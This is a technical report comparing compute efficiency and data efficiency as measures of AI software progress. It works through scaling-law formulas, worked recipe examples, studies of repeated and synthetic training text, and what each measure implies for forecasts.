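# Compute efficiency and data efficiency as measures of AI progress, and what each implies for forecasts

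## What compute efficiency and data efficiency measure

AI models improve partly because developers spend more on chips, electricity and text, and partly because they learn to get more out of a given budget. Gains that come without extra training computation are called software progress. Much of the literature calls them algorithmic progress, which is a little misleading because some come from better training data.

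There are two ways to measure such gains. Compute efficiency is how little computation a model needs in training to reach a fixed level of performance. Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little training data it needs to reach that level. Most published estimates are of compute efficiency, including those in *AI software progress*, a running collection of measurements from the research institute Epoch AI. A new training method can improve both, or it can improve one while worsening the other, in which case it isn't obvious whether the method counts as progress.

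### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a piece of text about three quarters as long as an English word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, of which there are often billions, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical p of about 5 per cent.

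Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole training run. A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. If a developer runs the same text through the model four times, it counts four times toward D but only once when measuring data efficiency, because the developer only had to obtain it once.

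To measure efficiency, researchers fix a performance threshold, such as a certain loss on a set of test documents, and compare how much compute or data different training recipes need to reach it. A recipe is the combination of model design, training procedure and settings. The efficiency multiplier is the old requirement divided by the new one, so a multiplier of 2 means that half the resource is enough. When the requirement keeps falling over the years, researchers often quote a halving time instead. A halving time of eight months is equivalent to a multiplier of about 2.8 a year, and one of sixteen months to about 1.7.

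Compute efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of performance, when the developer can choose any number of parameters and use as much text as the run can absorb. Data efficiency measures how little text is needed to reach a given level of performance, when model size, number of passes and compute can be as high as necessary. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) treats these as opposite limits of a single problem, one with unlimited text and limited compute, the other with fixed text and unlimited compute. It places present-day training somewhere between them.

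Two public contests have rules that come close to these definitions. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight H100 processors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, over which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Time on fixed hardware only approximates training compute, because better low-level code can shorten a run without reducing the number of operations.

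The Slowrun contest, by contrast, limits data. *q0* (2026), a paper on training with many passes over the same text, says that entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and no limit on compute or time, and the lowest loss wins. A reference curve converts that loss into a data efficiency. It shows the lowest loss that nanochat, an open training recipe, reaches with each amount of text. Nanochat needs 1 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.046, so an entrant who reaches it with 100 million has a data efficiency of 10.

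Figures of either sort depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, lists choices the definition leaves open, including the benchmark, the performance level and the direction of comparison. One can ask how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 algorithms, or how much less 2024 algorithms need to match those of 2020. The answers may differ, and Ho complains that people often conflate them. For image classifiers, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the effect of the threshold at about a factor of ten. Old methods can reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, which makes new algorithms look unimportant, but the old methods may fail to reach a hard threshold even with enormous amounts of compute.

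Data efficiency has the same weakness. On the Slowrun reference curve, going from 1.0 to 1.4 billion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.08, so an entrant who improves by that much moves from a score of 10 to 14. At the steep start of the curve, the same improvement corresponds to about 9 per cent more data.

### Two recipes

Suppose a baseline recipe reaches a target loss with 1.67 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, each seen once. Its training compute is 6 × 1.67 billion × 100 billion, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Recipe X reaches the same loss with half the parameters and the same tokens. Recipe Y reaches that loss with half the tokens but needs four times the parameters.

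| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Data multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 billion | 100 billion | 1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe X | 0.835 billion | 100 billion | 0.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | 2 |
| Recipe Y | 6.68 billion | 50 billion | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2 | 0.5 |

If each token passes through the model once, the compute multiplier is the parameter multiplier times the data multiplier. This gives 2 × 1 = 2 for X and ¼ × 2 = ½ for Y. Y therefore needs twice the baseline's compute, which makes it worse than the baseline on the usual measure.

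Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes software progress as "getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data". Neither X nor Y reduces both, so which one counts as progress for a developer depends on whether it is short of compute or data. A developer with 10²¹ FLOP and more web text than it can use will want X, which reaches the target with half that compute, while Y needs more compute than the developer has. A developer with plenty of chips but only 50 billion tokens, perhaps because it works in a language with few written texts, can reach the target with Y but not with X, which needs 100 billion tokens.

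For developers who can buy more compute and more data, the best recipe depends on prices. Let c be the price of 10²¹ FLOP and d the price of 100 billion tokens. The baseline costs c + d, X costs 0.5c + d, and Y costs 2c + 0.5d. X is cheaper than the baseline whenever compute has a price above zero. Y is cheaper than the baseline when d exceeds 2c, and cheaper than X when d exceeds 3c. If d is 2.5c, for example, Y is cheaper than the baseline, but X is the cheapest of the three. Qin and colleagues point out that the classical studies of how models improve with size assume fresh text is freely available. This amounts to setting d to zero, which makes Y more expensive than both X and the baseline.

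Researchers have found ways to save data by using more compute, and the reverse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put no limit on compute and estimate that, at 200 million tokens, their best combination of methods needs 5.17 times less data than their baseline. The best-known example of the reverse is the 2022 Chinchilla result, in which Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that correcting the balance between parameters and tokens cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. This saving comes from training smaller models on more text, so data efficiency fell as compute efficiency rose.

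Data multipliers also don't always reflect better algorithms, because developers can often save some data by training a larger model with an old recipe. If the baseline recipe could already reach the target with 50 billion tokens and a model four times the size, then Y is not a better algorithm, and its multiplier of 2 comes from using more compute. Slowrun scores are ambiguous for the same reason, since entrants have unlimited compute and the nanochat reference runs did not.

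### What "better on data" can mean

When people say that a model or a company has become better on data, they may mean that its algorithms learn more from the same text, which is data efficiency in the sense used so far. They may also mean that its text is better, so that a model learns more about the tasks in the test from a given amount, which is data quality. Or they may just mean that it has more text, which is a larger budget and not an efficiency gain. The three are easy to tell apart in an experiment that changes only the algorithm, only the quality of the text, or only the amount of text.

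The literature does not always separate data efficiency from data quality. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "data efficiency" to mean selecting better training examples, which this report calls data quality. Within data quality, Forethought distinguishes text that demonstrates familiar skills at a higher level from text that covers skills missing from the existing collection, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. Records of published models are not enough to determine how much data quality and data efficiency each contribute. Ho and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their method whether data requirements fell because the data improved or because algorithms made better use of it.

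In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) treat data quality as a variable separate from volume. In controlled experiments on translation and language modelling, they corrupted training text with measured amounts of noise and found that the loss responded predictably. Moderate corruption did little harm, and cleaner text allowed smaller models to reach the same loss, which also saves compute. Random noise is a crude substitute for the flaws in real web pages, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

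Filtering shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a developer finds that its model learns nothing from half of its 100 billion tokens, and removes them. The same model now reaches the target on 50 billion tokens with half the compute, so both multipliers are 2, which looks better than either X or Y. But the developer still had to collect 100 billion tokens to get those 50 billion. If it has run out of text to collect, filtering lowers its computing bill but doesn't give it any more text to train on.

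Training on text written by other models makes compute harder to count. Qin and colleagues train some of their models on paraphrases produced by another model, and they leave the compute used for paraphrasing out of training compute. This is common practice. Epoch AI notes in a newsletter post that when a larger model helps to train a smaller one, the usual counts cover only the smaller model. Some apparent compute efficiency therefore reflects compute that was used elsewhere and not counted.

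### Effective compute and effective data

Forecasters often combine budgets and efficiency gains into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since some reference year. If the multiplier is 4, a run of 10²¹ FLOP achieves what 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would have achieved with the old methods. OpenAI, whose 2020 study made compute the usual measure, compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation. Effective data applies the same idea to text, so 50 billion tokens with a data multiplier of 2 count as 100 billion.

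Ho and colleagues turn both into growth rates. They let effective data grow as D × exp(g(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ the reference year and g the yearly rate of improvement, and they treat effective parameters in the same way with a rate of their own. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For doubling times this gives

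1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data).

If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

In this scheme, a gain in data efficiency counts as an equal gain in compute efficiency if parameter efficiency stays the same. Recipe Y doesn't meet that condition, because its parameter efficiency falls by a factor of four while its data efficiency doubles. The literature uses "data efficiency" for two different quantities. In the work of Ho and colleagues, it means the saving in text for a model of a given size, while in Slowrun it means the saving for a model of any size. A figure for one is little help in estimating the other.

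All of this concerns training. Inference efficiency is a separate measure of how little computation a finished model needs to produce its answers. During inference, Y's larger model would also use about four times as much computation per token as the baseline.

A forecast of AI progress usually multiplies a projected budget by a trend in efficiency. Using the trend in compute efficiency assumes that there will be enough text to train on, while using the trend in data efficiency assumes that there will be enough compute. Kim and colleagues observe that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. If that continues, training recipes that save data by using more compute will become more valuable, but they will still count as losses on a compute-based index. A forecaster therefore has to decide which resource will run short before choosing which trend to extend.

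## How far compute can stand in for data

A developer that runs short of text can use more compute instead, by training a larger model or by training on the same text several times. Most estimates of how far this can go start from a 2022 formula. Researchers still use it as a reference, although later experiments have exposed several weaknesses in it.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted this formula to the losses:

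L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. The other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates that depend on α and β. With an exponent of 0.35, ten times the parameters cut the parameter term by a little more than half.

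Two sets of constants have been published. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a figure in the 2022 paper and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The original constants also imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train its own flagship model, Chinchilla.

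| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 constants | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, its predicted loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is E and the parameter and data terms contribute about 0.08 each. Gopher, an earlier model that used a similar amount of compute, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its parameter term is smaller, at 0.05, but its data term is 0.13, so its predicted loss is higher, at 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

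### The best split of a compute budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute and as much fresh text as it wants. Since compute is proportional to N × D, using 1 per cent more parameters means using about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The first change lowers the parameter term by α per cent of its value, and the second raises the data term by β per cent of its value. The loss is lowest when these two effects cancel out:

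α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

This is the condition for compute-optimal training. When α and β are nearly equal, as in the refit, it implies that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, which gives the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

### The largest saving from extra parameters

The same condition determines how much text a developer can save by using a larger model. Start from a compute-optimal run and call its data term Q. The parameter term is then (β/α)Q, so the two terms add up to (1 + β/α)Q. If the model becomes infinitely large, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to (1 + β/α)Q without changing the loss. Dividing the number of tokens by s multiplies the data term by s^β. The largest possible saving is therefore

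s = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, s is about 8.5, and with the refitted exponents it is about 7.1. Moving either refitted exponent by one standard error keeps s between 6.6 and 7.8. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds the figure to ten and uses it in an argument about human learning. To match Chinchilla's loss, an infinitely large model would still need just under 200 billion tokens.

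For a finite model with m times as many parameters, the saving is

s = [1 + (β/α)(1 − m^(−α))]^(1/β)

and the compute bill changes by a factor of m/s.

| Parameters | Data saving, 2022 constants | Compute, 2022 constants | Data saving, 2024 refit | Compute, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 1.8 | × 1.1 | 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| × 10 | 3.7 | × 2.7 | 3.5 | × 2.9 |
| × 100 | 6.0 | × 17 | 5.3 | × 19 |
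| unlimited | 8.5 | unlimited | 7.1 | unlimited |

Doubling a model from its compute-optimal size reduces the data needed to reach the same loss and takes little extra compute, because near that size the loss hardly changes when compute moves between parameters and tokens. Beyond that, the extra compute rises quickly. Going from ten to a hundred times the compute-optimal number of parameters requires more than six times as much compute and reduces the text needed by only about a third.

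These figures apply to a developer that starts from the compute-optimal split, and many don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a given training budget, and that developers deliberately train many models on far more text to get a small model that is cheap to run. The parameter term in such a model's loss is large, so enlarging the model saves more text than it would at the optimal split. If both exponents are 0.353, a larger model could in principle match one trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter while using 28 times less text. Returning to the optimal split accounts for a factor of four and also saves compute, and enlarging the model beyond that point accounts for the remaining factor of seven.

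The formula can also be used to check whether a new algorithm is really more data-efficient. Recipe Y, from the earlier example, needs 50 billion tokens where the old recipe needs 100 billion, but it uses a model four times the size. With the refitted constants, the old recipe would need only about 29 billion tokens if its model were also four times larger. Y would therefore be less data-efficient than the old recipe at the same model size, despite its data multiplier of 2. A fair test of data efficiency has to give the old algorithm as many parameters as the new one.

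### Data efficiency and parameter efficiency are not interchangeable

Suppose one new algorithm makes every parameter as useful as k parameters were before, which changes the parameter term to A/(kN)^α. Another does the same for tokens, which changes the data term to B/(kD)^β. Effective compute is proportional to effective parameters times effective data, so each algorithm raises it by a factor of k. The two therefore count equally in an index of compute efficiency. With unlimited fresh text, a developer can reach the same loss with either one for the same compute, after adjusting the split between parameters and tokens.

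They have different effects when the amount of text is fixed. The lowest loss that any model can then reach in a single pass is

E + B/D^β

because extra parameters can eliminate the parameter term but nothing else. A gain in data efficiency lowers this floor to E + B/(kD)^β. A gain in parameter efficiency leaves it where it was, and only allows a smaller model to get equally close to it.

With the refitted constants, the floor on loss for a dataset of 100 billion tokens is 2.015. A threefold gain in data efficiency lowers it to 1.949, but a threefold gain in parameter efficiency leaves it unchanged. A developer who needs a loss of 1.95 can therefore reach it with a large enough model after the data efficiency gain, but no amount of compute is enough after the parameter efficiency gain.

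If the size of the model is fixed instead, for example because it has to run on a phone, the floor is E + A/N^α, and only parameter efficiency lowers it. But a developer with more money can usually train a larger model, while it may not be able to find more text, so the floor set by data matters more for forecasts of what large budgets can achieve.

A forecaster who expects text to run short therefore needs to know how much of the growth in effective compute comes from each source. A tenfold gain could lower the floor in the example to 1.902 if it came entirely from data efficiency, but would leave the floor unchanged if it came entirely from parameter efficiency. Most published figures are for the total only.

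### Repeating the text

So far each token has passed through the model once. A developer can also make several passes over the same text, usually called epochs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much this helps. They assumed that each pass over the text teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation,

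effective data = D × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Here D is the number of different tokens, r is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant. If r is small, repeated text is almost as good as new text. As r grows, the effective data approaches a ceiling of D × (1 + R*).

They estimated R* at 15.4. At that value, four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, sixteen are worth 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times as much. The experiments supported the first part of this curve well. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. The common advice that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh data comes from this result.

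Muennighoff and colleagues also changed the parameter term. In the Chinchilla formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training text is a billion tokens long or a single token. This is wrong because the larger model has nothing more to learn from one token. They therefore made extra parameters lose value in the same way as extra passes, with a constant of 5.3, so any model counts as at most 6.3 times the compute-optimal size for its text. On 182 runs, many with heavy repetition, the new formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 14 per cent for the unmodified one.

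With their constants, extra parameters alone could reduce the text needed by a factor of at most 7.1 under the original formula, but only about 2.2 under the modified one. Extra parameters and unlimited repetition together could reduce it by a factor of about 9.8. By this estimate, compute can replace roughly nine tenths of the text, with most of the saving coming from repetition.

#### The Compute-Data scaling laws

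The 2023 law has the same ceiling for every model. Qin and colleagues replaced it in July 2026 with one that varies. Their Compute-Data scaling laws start from the Chinchilla formula and change the data term to

B/(D + ηD′)^β

where D is fresh text and D′ is text derived from it, either by repetition or by having another model paraphrase it. The factor η is the token effectiveness, which is the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one. It is 1 if derived tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they are worthless. For repeated text, r = D′/D is again the number of extra passes, and

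η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*))

This is the same curve as in 2023, except that R* now depends on the size of the model and on the number of fresh tokens per parameter:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The team trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that both exponents for repetition were negative, at about −0.4. The ceiling therefore falls as the model gets larger and as the amount of text per parameter increases. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give an R* of roughly 14 for a 30-million-parameter model and roughly 4 for a 600-million-parameter one. A version with a constant ceiling predicted the results noticeably worse.

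Under these laws, training a model of a given size falls into one of three regimes. It is compute-bound if more passes would still lower the loss. It is data-bound if the derived text can lower the loss no further and only new text would help. It is model-bound if there is so much text that only a larger model would do better. How far compute can stand in for data depends on the width of the compute-bound regime, which narrowed as models grew in these experiments. Qin's team extrapolates that four passes are right for models of around 3 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger ones. It also expects paraphrasing to stop helping at 7 billion parameters.

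The extrapolation is uncertain. When the team fitted its laws to models of up to 30 million parameters, they predicted the loss of the larger models with a typical error of about 8 per cent. Including models of 60 million parameters in the fit reduced the error to about 5 per cent. Both errors are large compared with the 0.5 per cent penalty that Muennighoff's team measured for four passes. The comparisons are easier to interpret because models with the same loss on new text also did equally well on standard tests, whether they had been trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text.

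#### A conflicting measurement

Two months later, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that repetition worked better when there was more text per parameter, the opposite of what the Compute-Data laws imply. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, and compared each run with models of the same size that had seen only fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Over eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 training tokens per parameter, and nothing at 5.

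Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to method. Qin's team calculated the value of a token by working backwards from a fitted formula, so where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in that value. Another possible reason is regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. Qin's team adjusted the strength of weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, to suit the amount of repetition, while Chai and Xiong kept one recipe throughout. Memorisation is worst when a model has many parameters and little text, so too little regularisation would make repetition look particularly bad in that case. Neither team tested this explanation. In both studies, the first repeat is nearly as good as new text and later repeats are less useful.

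In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison in the newer experiments, the model that repeated its text ended up with a higher loss than one that had seen the same text once. Formulas based on effective data can't account for this, because they can reduce the value of repeated tokens only to zero. Chai and Xiong fit their results better by adding a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. For 500 million unique tokens, the resulting formula gives the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes, and a higher loss if more compute is used.

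How soon a larger model stops reducing the amount of text needed seems to depend on regularisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 100 million tokens with much stronger weight decay than usual. Their model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.42, and one with 1.4 billion reached 3.35, despite having 14 parameters for every token of text. The value of 15.4 for R* may also be specific to its recipe, since Muennighoff's team used a conventional level of weight decay that later work found too weak for repeated text.

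### Where the formula is unreliable

The Chinchilla formula is an empirical fit. It adds separate terms for parameters and data, which implies that training on less text raises loss by the same amount for small and large models. This is the formula's weakest point, and the one that matters most for replacing data with compute. Xu and colleagues tested it with five model sizes and four datasets of 100 million to 400 million tokens, and found that having less text raised loss more for larger models.

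The same pattern appears in runs without repetition. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined hundreds of training runs and found that the Chinchilla formula was accurate when parameters and tokens were in balance, but off by several per cent of the loss when there were far too many of one for the other. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

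Setting k to 1 gives the original formula. For models much larger than those used in the fit, adding k reduced the error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on one set of runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on the other.

The compute-optimal condition and the expression for the maximum saving stay the same in this version, but the fitted exponents change. Videau and colleagues found that increasing parameters and text together helps more than the separate effects would suggest, which corresponds to a k below 1. To match the same observed fall in loss, α and β then have to be larger, which lowers the maximum saving. For example, if k were 0.5 and both exponents doubled from 0.353 to 0.706, the maximum would drop from 7.1 to 2.7. The figures of 7.1 and 8.5 are therefore probably too high as estimates of the saving from extra parameters alone.

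Errors of a few per cent also matter more than they seem, because most of the loss is E, which no amount of text can reduce. In the earlier example with 100 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.31, of which the data term is only 0.20. Raising the target loss by 1 per cent at the same model size cuts the text needed by about a quarter.

The formula also assumes that all the text comes from one distribution. Its constants are specific to a particular collection, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. The formula also doesn't cover adding a different kind of text, such as code. When Muennighoff's team replaced up to half of an 84-billion-token dataset with Python code, the resulting models did as well as before on 19 language tasks. A developer short of English prose may therefore have more usable text than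 a count of English tokens suggests.

Finally, a new algorithm may change the exponents. The effective-data approach assumes that an algorithm multiplies the value of each token by the same number at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents differed between types of model or changed over the years, which predicted the performance of published models almost as well as their preferred version. If an algorithm raised β from 0.366 to 0.40 and left B unchanged, its data multiplier would be about 6 for a dataset of 1 billion tokens and about 11 for one of 1 trillion. An experiment on the smaller dataset would underestimate the gain on the larger one by almost half.

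## Why one measure is used in place of the other

A forecaster who expects text to run short needs to know how fast data efficiency is improving, but most published estimates are of compute efficiency. Compute is much easier to count than data, and estimates of compute efficiency include some of the savings in data. These estimates can still be a poor guide to data efficiency, and compute efficiency has its own definition problems.

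### What counts as data

Token counts measure the amount of text, not the amount of information in it. A model can learn very different amounts from a page of a physics textbook and a page of advertising, even if both contain the same number of tokens. This is why Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data. The published models they compared also split text into tokens in different ways, so the same text can have different token counts for different models.

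Data efficiency is also hard to measure when models train on the same examples more than once. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the OpenAI study that made compute the usual measure, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much training different image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled images. AlexNet made 90 passes over the images, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed only 4. Hernandez and Brown call this a 22-fold gain in data efficiency, but both networks learned from the same images, so there is no gain if each image counts once. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied the same benchmark and counted each training image once, however many passes a model made over it.

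Researchers have no agreed way to count synthetic text either. Suppose a developer buys 10 billion tokens of news articles and has another model write 90 billion tokens of paraphrases. The dataset could count as 10 billion tokens, 100 billion, or something in between, as under the Compute-Data scaling laws. The count could arguably also include the text used to train the paraphrasing model, since some of what that model learned ends up in the paraphrases.

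In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions, so training produces its own data. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the largest projects on Atari video games went from 200 million frames per game (38.6 days of play) to 90 billion (47.6 years) in about five years. Developers did not have to collect those frames, because a simulator can generate as many as their processors can handle. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* similarly calls reinforcement learning for language models "a kind of synthetic data generation". If a model attempts 1,000 mathematics problems 100 times each and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, its training data could be counted as 1,000 problems, 100,000 attempts or 500 million tokens.

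### Why compute is easier to count

A FLOP is an arithmetic operation whether the model is processing news articles, photographs or game frames, so researchers can compare compute across fields. They can also estimate it when a paper doesn't report it. Erdil and Besiroglu did this in two ways. One was to multiply the operations needed to process a single example by three, to include the work of adjusting the parameters, and then by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. The other was to multiply the number of processors by the training time, the processors' maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved, which they often assumed to be 30 per cent.

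The two methods can be used to check each other. The first method gives about 10²¹ FLOP for the baseline recipe in the earlier example. The second would also give about 10²¹ if the developer reported using ten processors for four days, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and we assumed they ran at 30 per cent of that speed. If they actually ran at 45 per cent, the estimate would be a third too low. That error is small compared with many of the efficiency gains researchers are trying to measure.

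These methods work only if developers publish the necessary details. Epoch AI notes that the training compute of recent models is often unknown, and that there is too little public information to estimate a trend for post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The cost of a FLOP also varies. Hernandez and Brown leave out savings from less precise arithmetic and from keeping processors busier. They found that the FLOP needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet fell tenfold in about four years, while the dollar cost of reaching that accuracy in DawnBench, a public contest, fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year.

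Hernandez and Brown give two reasons for measuring compute. Computer scientists already judge algorithms for problems such as sorting by how many operations they need, and computation had usually limited Hernandez and Brown's own research more than memory or communication between processors had. They don't claim that compute efficiency measures data efficiency. In its summary of the study, OpenAI lists sample efficiency as a separate measure and calls it "key when we're in a low data regime", which it says is true of many tasks of interest.

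Training compute is about 6ND, so it reflects some reductions in data use, but it doesn't show whether a reduction came from fewer tokens (D) or fewer parameters (N). Compute efficiency is also easier to estimate than data or parameter efficiency. Epoch AI reports that, with small technical changes, the analysis by Ho and colleagues could attribute most of the gain to parameter efficiency instead of data efficiency, while the estimate for compute efficiency was much more stable. In the earlier example, parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12. Effective compute still doubles every 8 months if those two figures are swapped.

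### Studies that count samples

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also measured progress by the number of samples a system needs. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a game. Dorner defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score. Dorner's stated reason for using this measure is that experience is easier to collect in simulation than in the real world. A robot learns slowly by trial and error and may break, so an algorithm that needs billions of samples is of little use outside a simulator. Dorner therefore treats sample efficiency as an indicator of economic usefulness and does not present it as a proxy for compute efficiency.

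Later papers compare the two measures. Dorner concludes that sample efficiency has improved at rates comparable to those for compute efficiency in deep learning, and Ho and colleagues observe that their estimate for compute is within the range of Dorner's results. Neither comparison converts samples into compute. Total compute is the number of samples times the compute per sample, so the rates are equivalent only if the compute per sample stays about the same.

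There is some evidence that compute per sample did not change much for the Atari results. Dorner notes that the algorithms behind most of the improvement used networks of the same size. Some of them trained a second network or learned from the same sample several times, which takes more compute, but Dorner judges that the increase was usually modest and calls for more research on this.

### Where compute efficiency is ambiguous

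#### The performance threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how long the compute needed for image classification took to halve at five levels of accuracy. The last column of the table shows these halving times as yearly multipliers.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Halving time in months | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
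| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

AlexNet's accuracy was about 63 per cent, and the best recent models without extra training data reached about 87 per cent. Halving times vary more than tenfold with the accuracy threshold, mostly because of the rise from 84 to 88 per cent. The choice of threshold makes little difference between 60 and 80 per cent. Similarly, Hernandez and Brown were surprised to find a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months at that of ResNet-50, a considerably better network, though the ResNet-50 figure comes from comparing only two models.

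A shortage of data can produce this kind of sensitivity. Suppose a new algorithm triples data efficiency, and each developer has at most 100 billion tokens and uses each token only once. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the old algorithm needs 3 times as much compute as the new one to reach a loss of 2.20, about 5 times as much to reach 2.10, and about 20 times as much to reach 2.05. The old algorithm cannot reach a loss below 2.015 with any amount of compute. If text were unlimited, the multiplier would be 3 at every target loss. A very large compute multiplier near the frontier may therefore mean that the old algorithm has run out of data.

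Measured compute efficiency also depends on small details of the experiment. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped there, the total gain in compute efficiency by 2019 would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the models' parameters changed during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without noticeably affecting final accuracy.

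Erdil and Besiroglu avoid choosing a threshold by fitting one statistical model to results at many levels of accuracy. Ho describes this as averaging over thresholds, and warns that it takes a lot of data and assumes a formula that is unlikely to be exactly right. Other changes are hard to express as efficiency at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the examples of training on human feedback and the ability to handle images, which a text-only model can't gain however much compute its developer uses.

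#### The direction of comparison

Suppose an old algorithm's best model used 10²⁰ FLOP, and a new algorithm can match it with 10¹⁹. Scaling the new algorithm down gives a multiplier of 10. Now suppose the new algorithm's best model used 10²³ FLOP, and the old algorithm would need 10²⁵ to match it. Scaling the old algorithm up gives a multiplier of 100. The two multipliers would be equal only if the new algorithm's advantage didn't depend on scale.

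Some algorithms lose their advantage entirely when scaled down. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern type of image network, performed poorly when given the same compute as a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. They compare this to a method whose running time starts higher but grows more slowly with the size of the problem, so that it's faster only on large problems.

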